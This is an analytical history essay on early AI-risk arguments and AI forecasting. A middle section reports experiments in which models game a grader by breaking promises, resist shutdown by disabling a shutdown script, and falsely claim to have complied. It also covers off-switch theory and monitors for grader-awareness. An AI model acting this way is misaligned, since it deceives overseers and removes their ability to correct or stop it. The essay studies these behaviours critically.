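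By 2016 Yudkowsky had stopped defending particular years. In a reader's comment published by Econlib (2016), he wrote that timelines were the hardest part of the subject to forecast, and made "the much stronger statement that nobody else has good knowledge either". He gave the example of Fermi, who supposedly said, two years before he ran the first reactor, that useful nuclear energy was fifty years away. Yudkowsky admitted the following year that he had lost his source for this. A better documented case is Wilbur Wright, who recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, though the two of them flew in 1903.

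Such stories show that even the people closest to an invention can fail to anticipate it, but not how often this happens, because people rarely retell the stories in which an expert correctly predicted that an invention was fifty years away. Researchers in the 1950s hoped to see nuclear fusion power stations within a few decades, and there are still none.

### Forecasts and capabilities in late 2026

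By December 2026, AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had helped solve some of the most famous problems in mathematics. But Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own research in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

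AGI in the full sense had therefore not arrived. The researchers who told Yudkowsky in 2001 that he expected it much too soon were right, since the dates he favoured were at least sixteen years too early. But many of them had also expected progress to stay slow, and it sped up after 2012.

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, whereas the field remembers forecasters overestimating it. Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that nearly everybody had expected too little. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined 90 billion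 dollars of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they had reached 100 billion by July. Even Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of the year. They had reached 94 per cent by September.

Todd's comparison covers short-term forecasts of test scores and sales. People can be too cautious in these forecasts and still be too hopeful about when a machine will be able to do everything, because the last few abilities may be the hardest. Still, the comparison shows that discounting AI forecasts, which served people well in the 1970s, would have misled them in 2025.

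Forecasts of AGI itself still differed by decades. *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026) reported the DeepMind co-founder's latest estimate. By "minimal AGI", Legg means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of intellectual task people can typically do. He had hardly changed his date since he gave Kruel an even chance by 2028, although Kruel had asked about something harder.

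The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) asked a panel when AI would meet a much higher standard, outperforming professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by the end of the century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

Both forecasts could be correct. A machine might match a typical person at typical tasks in 2027 and still be worse than the best tax lawyers or air traffic controllers twenty years later. Open Philanthropy (2016) had noted that when a machine reaches human level at the last occupation on any such list, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many of the others. A date for "every occupation" is therefore a date for the last one, and is little help in predicting when AI will transform or endanger the rest of the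 economy.

The definitions probably do not explain the whole gap, because Legg and the median superforecaster also seem to expect different rates of progress. Todd's results give some reason to think the superforecasters' date is too late, and a smaller reason to think Legg's is too early, since he helps lead an AI company.

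## Could useful safety work be done before the systems existed?

Many researchers who thought AGI was remote also thought that nobody could make a machine safe before knowing how it worked. This second view doesn't depend on when AGI arrives, and what became of the early writers' work is fairly good evidence about it. Most of their technical designs are useless to anyone training a language model, but some of their warnings describe behaviour that researchers now measure in experiments. People still disagree about whether it is hard to tell a machine what people value.

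### A programming language and two designs for a mind

The Singularity Institute's most practical early project was Flare, a programming language for an AI that would rewrite itself. Singularity Institute (2001) proposed storing programs, their data and ideally their running state as XML, a format made of nested, labelled elements. Anyone can add a new label to an XML file without disturbing the rest.

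The Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes how an AI would use notes and tests attached to code. A programmer could attach a note that a piece of code must have no side effects, and a test of its speed. The AI could read the note, change the code, check whether the new version broke the rule, and time it. This way, it could begin improving itself before it was clever enough to decipher machine code.

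Samantha Atkins, who had already criticised the plan, objected in July 2001 to building an AI on a format meant for moving data between programs. She said she could "scarcely think of a more crippled way" to write and maintain something so sophisticated. The institute launched the project, Flare, that month anyway and hoped to write the first line of code in late August. It cancelled the project in 2003.

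The institute estimated that at least nine-tenths of self-improving AI was cognitive science, and it never expected a programming language to produce intelligence. Yudkowsky's design documents were meant to supply the cognitive science. "Coding a Transhuman AI" set out the components and overall architecture of a complete mind. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, it described itself as "the first serious attempt to design an AI" that could become smarter than people. *Milestones for GISAI*, a message to SL4 about a later version of the design, gives three stages. The program first modifies itself without understanding what it is doing, then uses its growing intelligence to understand its own design, and finally brings its skills up to human level or acquires more computing power until the Singularity.

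"Levels of Organization in General Intelligence", which Yudkowsky circulated in draft in April 2002, was more theoretical. In it he divided a mind into five levels (code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation) and tried to explain how each makes the next possible. By 2005 he was planning to use a successor theory that he called considerably deeper than anything he had put online.

All of this work assumed that people would design the parts of the mind and that the machine would improve them by reading its own code. The code that runs a basic language model can be a few hundred lines long, and it reveals almost nothing about what the model can do, because the model's abilities lie in numbers learned during training. Nobody designs separate levels for concepts and thoughts. Researchers who want to know how the model works inside have to study it after it is trained, and Flare-style notes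 on the source code would not help them.

The stages also came in a different order. A language model picks up general knowledge and programming skill from human writing without modifying itself, and people use it to improve AI only later. It learns ordinary programming languages from the code and comments people have put online, so it doesn't need one designed to be easy for machines. The institute had planned to write its prototype in Python if Flare was not ready, and Python became the main language of deep learning.

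The institute's later mathematics is harder to judge. From 2013 it concentrated on technical research. "Logical Induction", a 2016 paper, is about how an ideal reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. The paper may be a major breakthrough, as Timelines Wiki calls it, but it has no visible role in how companies train or test their models.

### Wrong goals and off switches

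The early writers' warnings have lasted better than their designs. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces AI safety back to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, and credits the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning the two writers' concerns into a technical agenda. The 2016 paper's five problems included harmful side effects and "reward hacking", in which a system earns its reward in a way its makers did not intend. The paperclip and smiling-face examples had already illustrated both problems, but engineers could look for side effects and reward hacking in small systems they already had.

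Mathematicians and computer scientists also made Omohundro's claim about off switches more precise. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Turner and others proved in 2021 that, under certain conditions, most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, because being off rules out every other outcome. Suppose a machine can end up in any of 101 states, one of which is "off". If its goal ranks the states at random, "off" comes first only once in 101 times. Goals that make a machine consistently prefer to sit still are therefore possible but rare, which answers one objection to the claim but leaves Goertzel's objection that nobody picks a goal at random.

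"The Off-Switch Game", a 2017 analysis by Hadfield-Menell and others, is close to Yudkowsky's 2001 idea of a machine that doubts its own goals. Suppose a machine thinks an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 if the owner switches the machine off whenever the action would be bad, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. But if the machine is certain that the action is worth 10, and the owner would switch it off by mistake one time in twenty, waiting is worth 9.5 and disabling the switch is worth 10. The result is elegant, but developers do not know how to put this kind of doubt into a trained network and check that it is there.

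### Three experiments on trained models

These theorems concern ideal agents, and a trained network may behave quite differently. Researchers could not experiment on real models until the models existed. The best recent experiments test particular steps of the early argument.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether training teaches a model to do what its developers want or to aim for a high score from its grader, the automatic process that evaluates its work. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. The researchers, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and from OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

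The researchers trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, news articles and manuals. One copy learned that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how a model behaves, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Each copy then did a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish only by breaking that promise. They ran each case about 300 times.

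| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version had already broken the promise about 87 per cent of the time before it saw any of the documents, so the large change is the fall to 9 per cent. It was honest mainly when it expected the grader to reward honesty. In one run the researchers chose as an illustration, it recalled that OpenAI's leaders treated any broken commitment as a failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and wrote "This is explicit deception" before going ahead.

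A second task, falsifying reports, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and leaders, though the increase was small or uncertain on two of the four main tests.

Højmark and colleagues tested one step in Yudkowsky's argument against Hibbard. Yudkowsky had warned that training a machine on a measure of what people want could produce a machine that pursues the measure, and that nobody would notice until the measure no longer matched what people want. Højmark and colleagues made the two differ, and the version with more training followed the measure much more closely. They did not test whether a model would keep such a goal for years or take drastic action to achieve it. The versions they used also lacked the safety training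 that companies normally add before release.

Zhang and colleagues tested AI agents for self-preservation using 142 scenarios in which a simulated person gives the agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept being shut down, hand its work to a replacement or report its own mistake. The agent can act through simulated software tools. Two language models judge its behaviour, and fixed rules check the record of its actions to see whether it took the necessary step. In one scenario, the agent is a research assistant that learns that stopping for a security update means permanent deletion. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replied that it would keep running in the background, and it never used the shutdown tool.

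Across 15 models, agents acted to preserve themselves in 26.4 per cent of the conversations, and in 70 per cent of those cases the person did not get the outcome they needed. In 43 per cent of the cases the agent appeared to comply but, according to the record, never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. The rate was highest, 69 per cent, when the decision involved giving up access or computing power, which fits Omohundro's prediction that machines will hold on to resources. When the researchers changed the threat from deletion to restriction, the share of conversations in which the agent blocked the outcome fell from 24 to 12 per cent.

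These results resemble what Omohundro described, but they are a weak test of his claim. His chess robot stays on because it cannot win games while switched off. An agent in one of these scenarios might be reasoning that way, or it might be imitating the many stories about machines that refuse to die. Zhang and colleagues define self-preservation by what an agent does and make no claim about its reasons. They found that agents sometimes cited their own fate and sometimes cited the task, and only the second reason resembles the chess robot's. Rates of self-preservation ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, two models from the same company. The low rate shows that a capable model need not preserve itself, which is consistent with Omohundro's view that designers could counteract the drives.

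An earlier experiment by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, comes closer to Omohundro's reasoning. An agent had work to finish when a script was about to shut down its computer. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 with one. The Claude and Gemini models nearly always let the shutdown go ahead. The large fall suggests that o3 was mostly removing an obstacle to its task and had no strong preference for staying on. This is roughly what Omohundro predicted, self-preservation as a means to another end, though one sentence of instruction nearly eliminated it. The seven remaining runs still matter, because a 7 per cent failure rate is too high for an off switch.

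Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 earlier studies of models available up to mid-2025. They rated the evidence for both reward hacking and self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that it points towards the danger but has serious flaws. Their main criticism was that artificial tests may not predict what models do in ordinary use, and the three experiments above share this weakness.

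They added that researchers may never be able to responsibly run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. Yudkowsky had given the same reason for working out as much as possible beforehand.

### Does a model that understands values solve the problem?

Language models can answer questions about right and wrong sensibly, which hardly anyone in the 2000s expected so early. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, a person asks a machine to get their mother away from a burning building, and the machine throws her out instead of carrying her. The wish had left out nearly everything the person cared about, including the mother's health. A modern chatbot would understand that the person wanted her brought out unharmed.

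Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, asked whether this should make people at MIRI more optimistic. He separated three achievements that people often run together:

- An AI understands what people value.
- Engineers have a usable function, something they can ask how good any outcome is and get a reliable answer.
- An AI is motivated to bring about the outcomes that the function rates highly.

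Barnett agreed that MIRI had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, did not settle whether an AI could be made to act on them. His argument was about specifying those values. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and it gave its answers openly, where engineers could use them. To show that MIRI had considered this difficult, Barnett quoted Nate Soares, then its executive director, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting people's preferences would be "no easy task" and in a 2017 talk called the story of the sorcerer's apprentice a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. Barnett concluded that this half of the problem had turned out easier than MIRI said.

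Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part was shaping what the machine prefers, because a machine can predict a preference perfectly without sharing it. In his view, the complexity of human values mattered because it made the right preferences a small target. Barnett answered that he had explicitly said he was not accusing MIRI of the mistake Yudkowsky was denying.

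Another commenter compared a program that asks GPT-4 what is good to one that phones a stranger and asks, which nobody would call progress. Others replied that a stranger is slow and lacks context, while a language model can be part of the AI itself and follow every step of its reasoning. This is a good answer if the AI's decisions actually depend on the language model.

The historical record partly supports both sides. In 2012 Muehlhauser told Hibbard that being able to learn human values does not imply wanting to fulfil them, so MIRI's use of that distinction predates GPT-4. But the early texts also discussed at length how wishes go wrong when somebody writes them down, and that difficulty has shrunk. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded that the two of them had not expected AI to become so good at language before it could match people at science.

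Whether Barnett's function is good enough depends on how hard a machine searches for outcomes that score well. Suppose a model wrongly approves one bad plan in a thousand. An assistant choosing among three ordinary plans will rarely be misled. But if a powerful machine considers a million plans, of which only 100 are good, the model will approve about 1,000 bad ones. Even if it also approves all the good ones, about ten of every eleven approved plans will be bad, so the machine will probably pick a bad one. A function as reliable as an ordinary person's judgment may therefore be enough for today's assistants but inadequate for the superintelligence Yudkowsky had in mind.

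The promise-breaking experiment is relevant to the third achievement. The late version of o3 could state correctly what OpenAI's leaders wanted and still did something else, so a trained model can understand what people want without being motivated to do it. Most of the time, though, people who give a chatbot an instruction get roughly what they meant.

### The argument as Yudkowsky and Soares restated it

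In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares rebuilt the case around trained networks. They argue that engineers grow modern AIs rather than design them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody knows what drives this gives the AI. They mainly compare this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sweet food because it was a good source of energy. People then invented sweeteners with no calories. Similarly, they expect an AI's drives to fit its training at first, then produce quite different behavior once it is clever enough to create new options. They argue that a superintelligence with such drives would use the world's resources for its own purposes and defeat any human resistance. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building one.

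According to Roytburg and Miller, Yudkowsky now holds that any superintelligence built with current methods will be uncontrollable and cause human extinction. This is a stronger version of his 2006 argument about technical failure, which he illustrated with the story of the tank detector. The argument no longer depends on a machine that rewrites its own source code. Whose wishes the machine should carry out also hardly matters on this view, because nobody can reliably install any chosen goal.

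The comparison with evolution supports the claim that training can produce drives nobody intended, but it gives weaker support to the claim that the result will almost certainly be fatal. Developers can test a model, look inside it to some extent and retrain it if they find a problem, whereas evolution had no such way to correct the human sweet tooth. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that this stops working once the machine is strong enough to resist, or clever enough to behave well until then. They may be right, but then good behaviour by current models is only weak evidence against the book's conclusion, and a sceptic has no easy way to test it.

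The book's authors had spent years trying to solve the technical problem before the machines arrived. They now wanted to stop the machines because nobody had solved it, so their remedy is also a verdict on preparing in advance.

### Karnofsky's objections

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had predicted in 2012 that this kind of preparation would fail. Supporters of the Singularity Institute kept asking him to recommend it to donors, and he explained his refusal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he published on LessWrong, where they would read it.

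Karnofsky considered the institute's best case, in which it had designed an AI with a friendly goal and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument for its safety. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent if anyone switched it on, because complicated plans usually fail when people cannot test and correct them. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor, who pointed out that cryptographers often prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof, or find that it proved the wrong thing.

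Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. Tools and agents both work out which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then explains the result to its user, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool because it scores routes, displays the best one, and leaves the driver to decide what to do. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Since nearly all existing software could run as a tool, he thought that people should expect AGI to work that way too, and that they could use it to study safety before they built any agent.

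Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft and said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. He put the argument about tools in the second group. Yudkowsky (2012) then made two main points against that argument in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*.

Yudkowsky argued that a tool AI could cause harm just by explaining its plans. If Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and someone asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of positions, which is too large to read. A tool therefore has to choose what to tell its user, and its rule for choosing can go wrong. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a LessWrong commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the tool answers that he will certainly die soon. He kills himself, which makes the prediction accurate and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

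His other point was that most software already acts without human approval. A computer rearranges its memory without anyone's permission, and trading programs buy and sell faster than anyone could approve. People are often too slow or too expensive to involve in each decision. A system administrator commenting on Karnofsky's post said that in his daily work he would write a program to answer a question and, once it did so reliably, let it act with as little human input as possible.

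Karnofsky's forecast held up well for about a decade. The first large language models were tools in his sense, since they produced text and a person decided what to do with it. He was also right that producing a suggestion and acting on it are separable. The same model can suggest a change to a program in a chat window or make the change itself, depending on the software around it. But he underestimated how readily people would connect the two steps. He had expected anyone who built an agent to be ignoring conventional wisdom out of greed for power. Companies did it for the administrator's reason, because approving every step is tedious. Zhang and colleagues describe organisations that now let agents schedule work, update customer records and edit files.

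Yudkowsky was therefore right about what people would do with tools. His claim that a tool would be nearly as hard to make safe as an agent has less support, because a chatbot can at most argue against its own deletion, while an agent can leave the shutdown tool unused and say that it has complied.

Karnofsky's point about feedback has held up better than his point about tools. The designs the institute worked out without systems to test them on came to nothing, and the evidence about reward-seeking came from people who could train a model, change one thing and train it again. But feedback is useful only if a system behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues taught their models about the grader through documents partly because a capable model may recognise a stated preference as a test. In one of their examples, a model chose to side with users because it predicted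 that graders would reward this. Yudkowsky had expected testing to become unreliable as machines grew more capable, and there are now early signs of this.

Karnofsky had also compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. He first used the comparison in a 2011 discussion, published by GiveWell (2011), with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a supporter of the institute. Tallinn had suggested research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally, but admitted that their value was hard to judge so far ahead.

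Part of Tallinn's idea now exists. Højmark and colleagues describe a monitor that Anthropic used on the internal activity of its model Claude Opus 4.8 during training. In about 5 per cent of sampled episodes, the monitor found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, although neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Tallinn had roughly the right kind of device in mind, but nobody could have built this one in 2011, because it depends on patterns that researchers had to find inside a trained network.

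## Whose judgement about timing does this history support?

Neither side in this history was good at judging when AI would advance. Yudkowsky's early predictions did not come true by the dates he gave, and the researchers on AAAI's 2009 panel did not foresee the advances their own field was about to make. One of the panel's two chairs admitted this less than six years later.

### How opinion moved after 2009

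In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a January 2015 talk, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. Warnings about risk had come from outside AI, and the general feeling was that they were too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". He wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently, because progress seemed to be speeding up dramatically. His remark about outsiders is the most direct evidence that the writers' lack of standing counted against them. But he was recalling the mood of a group, and he did not say whether its members had read the writers' arguments.

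Selman thought the change came mainly because machine perception had started to work. For decades, researchers had developed methods of reasoning, search and planning that needed a description of the world as input, and no camera or microphone could supply a good one. In his view, even Stanley, the car that won the 2005 desert race, had driven around "blind".

Anyone who judged AI in 2009 by what complete robots could do would have missed how much of the work was already done. Suppose a robot has to recognise the objects in a room and then choose a sensible action. If it recognises them 10 per cent of the time and chooses well 90 per cent of the time, it completes the task 9 per cent of the time, and even perfect planning would only raise that to 10 per cent. If recognition then improves to 90 per cent, the robot succeeds 81 per cent of the time with no change to its planning.

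Selman added that the field had not anticipated the success of deep learning. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, and many researchers had moved away from neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, who had kept working on them, was not on the 2009 panel. Consulting more distinguished people does not remove a blind spot that they can all share.

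The researchers Selman described changed their minds because advanced AI seemed closer. He mentioned no new argument about what a machine's goals would be. Changing one's mind because AI seems closer is reasonable for someone like Paul Cohen, who had put the danger near zero only because nobody was close to building such a machine.

Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, gave a fuller account of his colleagues' attitudes in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). In the late 1990s he had run a workshop called "The Big Picture", and came away thinking that most people in AI were not interested in the long-term effects of succeeding. He gave several reasons why this had lasted:

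- The idea of dangerous machines belonged to science fiction and to a fringe of the field, "usually lacking strong technical credentials".
- Researchers who believed in the benefits of AI sometimes took talk of risk as an attack by people who feared technology.
- Time spent on distant risks was time taken from their own projects.
- Nobody had a framework for studying the question rigorously.

Russell, one of the most prominent researchers to take up the cause, thought the case for putting the subject off was weaker than it had been five to ten years before. That implies the case was stronger between 2004 and 2009, so even he did not say that his colleagues had been foolish to wait.

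Two events then made the subject respectable. In 2014 Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which set out at length and in a philosopher's prose many arguments that had circulated on mailing lists and blogs. In January 2015 about eighty people met in San Juan for a conference, which the Future of Life Institute described in *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The organising committee included Russell, the three founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 panel.

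AAAI's 2009 panel had included none of the Friendly AI writers. In Puerto Rico, Selman spoke in the same session as Bostrom, Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk, and Yudkowsky, Vinge and Legg joined the discussion. Hanson and Hibbard also attended. The group photograph shows at least five members of the AAAI panel: Selman, Tom Dietterich, Tom Mitchell, Margaret Boden and David Parkes. According to Futurism's *What is AI?*, most of the AI researchers at the conference guessed that human-level AI would arrive before 2060, though people who thought the subject silly presumably did not attend.

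An open letter followed, which Selman helped write (Ju 2015). Its signatories called for research on making AI beneficial as well as capable. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark drafted the accompanying list of research priorities, with comments from Horvitz, Dietterich, Selman and Hibbard among others. People could sign the letter without expecting a catastrophe, and Selman saw no consensus on what to do. He preferred building safeguards into AI systems to restricting the technology. On one slide he called this "Friendly AI by design" and credited Russell, although the phrase "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's.

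### Where the panel's members ended up

Members of the 2009 panel watched the same progress and came to different conclusions. Selman signed the March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of more powerful systems for six months. Two months later, Horvitz signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Dietterich had attended the Puerto Rico conference as AAAI's president, but he refused to sign the March letter and complained of its scary rhetoric and lack of workable policies. Mitchell spoke in Puerto Rico about how and when people might create human-level AI, and his later public work has mostly been about AI and jobs.

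Andrew Ng, who had built AI at Google and was then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known case against worrying. In a February 2015 interview, published by Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, he said that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". Either might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now. He repeated the comparison in March 2016 and was more concerned about unemployment, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

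Ng also gave a technical reason. Translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet they translated much worse than people. He concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms.

Ng was right that something was missing, but researchers soon found part of it. In June 2017 a team at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which translate very well. These models still train on far more text than any person reads, so Ng was also right that people learn differently. But he was wrong to treat a missing idea as a sign that the wait would be very long. Russell later offered another comparison, in which people are already planning to move everyone to Mars and nobody has asked what they will breathe there.

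Ng did not change his mind. By June 2023 he was questioning the danger itself as well as its timing. He wrote that month that he did not understand how AI posed a risk of human extinction, and asked to discuss it with people who thought it did.

Oren Etzioni, another panel member and for years the head of the Allen Institute for AI, also remained a sceptic. In 2016 he asked AAAI's elected fellows when they expected superintelligence. Of the 80 who replied, 67.5 per cent said it was more than 25 years away and 25 per cent said it would never arrive. He presented this as evidence that experts did not see a threat. But he asked only about timing, and someone who expects superintelligence in thirty years may be very worried about it.

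These six people are about a quarter of the panel, and the others may have changed their views less or said less in public. Still, the six show that being an expert in 2009 did not determine what a person would think by 2023. Experts such as Horvitz and Ng disagree, so anyone who wants to defer to "the experts" has to choose between them.

### Should people discount the next alarm?

Some people conclude from this history that forecasters have been wrong about AI so often that new predictions deserve little attention. The best advocate of this view is the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who said in 1997 that nobody discussed human-level robots in polite society. Brooks (2017) wrote that people had overestimated AI "again and again", in the 1960s and the 1980s, and he believed they were doing so once more. He also quoted the futurist Roy Amara's remark that people overestimate a technology in the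 short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks thought both halves probably applied to AI, so the remark helps little with timing unless someone knows when the long run begins.

Brooks did more than criticise. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about cars, AI and space travel, and he promised to score them every year until 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that they had held up pretty well and that, if anything, he had been "a little too optimistic". That August Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, settled seven more ahead of time, which left nothing dated before 2030 to score. Some examples:

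| What Brooks predicted in 2018 | Not before | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric cars make up 30 per cent of US car sales | 2027 | Below 8.5 per cent in 2025 |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | The leading company was aiming for ten cities in 2026 |
| A robot that gives old people physical help with several tasks | 2028 | No reliable demonstration of even one |
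| An agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | 2023 (and by 2027) | Brooks counts large language models |
| A robot that seems as intelligent and faithful as a dog | 2048 | Still open |

This is a much better record than that of the companies Brooks was answering, and few commentators let their predictions be checked in this way. Hiltzik (2026), in *A leading technologist deflates hype over robots*, thought people should be thankful to him. But the form of the predictions helps him, because all eighteen of those about cars and roads say that something will not happen before a given year, or before 2050, and only one adds a date by which it should happen. If a robot nurse arrives in 2090, "not before 2028" still counts as correct. Such predictions are a fair test of whether Brooks was too pessimistic, but they are scored the same whether his date was close or decades too early.

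Some of the scoring also depends on judgement. Brooks predicted that no driverless taxi service would let passengers freely choose their pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, already appears to run such a service. He reasonably objects that its cars are not what companies had promised, because they rely on people who advise them remotely and others who come out to shut a door. But he agreed to count cars with remote human help towards his prediction about fifty cities, and by that standard his 2032 prediction has failed.

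He also judges himself generously on language models. He admits that he had no idea they would be the next big thing and that he was lucky with the year. But he had predicted something "beyond deep learning", and he explains in the same scorecard that language models are built on deep neural networks.

A forecaster's record also depends on which predictions he chooses to publish. Brooks made many of his in reply to extravagant claims, including those of SpaceX's chief executive, and such claims usually fail. He also describes one forecast that he wisely left out. At the end of 2017, when a bitcoin cost about 13,000 dollars, he nearly predicted when the price would fall to 200, but decided that he knew too little about the market.

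Most of Brooks's successes concern machines that work in streets and homes, where a company must deal with clutter, regulators and the cost of building things. They support doubts about a sudden spread of household robots but are weaker evidence about software. In 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course, and argued from this that self-improving AI was a long way off. His statement about existing programs was a poor guide to how soon they would improve, since within nine years AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories.

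An unreliable prediction that AI is close is also not evidence that it is far off. Suppose the chance of human-level AI arriving in any decade is 10 per cent, and enthusiasts announce every decade that it is close. Because they always say this, their announcement gives a listener no reason to move from 10 per cent. The earlier decades in which it failed to arrive may justify a lower figure, but the enthusiasts' exaggeration does not. Someone who discounts them completely still has to base a forecast on something else, such as the improvement in perception that changed Selman's mind.

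### Should people wait for an alarm?

The opposite lesson is that experts' comfort in 2009 deserved very little weight, so people should not wait for visible progress before acting. Yudkowsky made the fullest case for this in October 2017 in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time. Students sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 per cent of the time. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing.

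If three students had each reacted independently, at the same rate as students who were alone, at least one would have reported the smoke 98 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky's explanation was that nobody wants to look frightened, so each person stays calm and takes the others' calm as a sign of safety. He argued that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave. He thought AI would never have one, because people could dispute every sign of danger until AGI existed.

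He gave reasons to distrust experts who felt that AGI was far away. The date depends on what the best-informed project knows, and most experts are not part of it. They also judge the distance by how hard their work feels, even though their tools keep improving. He estimated that by 2017 one computer science graduate could do in a week almost anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. But researchers at the frontier always work on what is still difficult, so their work never starts to feel easy.

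At a conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. One was putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them, and the other was scoring 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to understand. In 2015, Selman had used one as an example of an open problem: "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam." The reader has to work out whether "it" means the ball or the table.

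The forecast about Winograd schemas only just came true, since programs reached about 90 per cent in 2019. Household robots have progressed much more slowly. These outcomes support Yudkowsky's point about short forecasts for software and Brooks's point about machines in people's homes.

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), a discussion on the community site MetaFilter, two readers questioned the essay's choice of cases. One objected that Yudkowsky offered a couple of anecdotes, about Fermi and Wilbur Wright, and no evidence that they were typical. Another thought AI had the opposite problem, because people had been saying it was ten years away for longer than he had been alive.

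A LessWrong reader used a die to show how hindsight can mislead. Someone rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one should always expect to need twenty more rolls, even just before the one comes up. Similarly, if an invention has a 2 per cent chance of arriving each year, an expert can correctly say "fifty years on average" every year until it arrives, even though the last of those estimates will look foolish afterwards.

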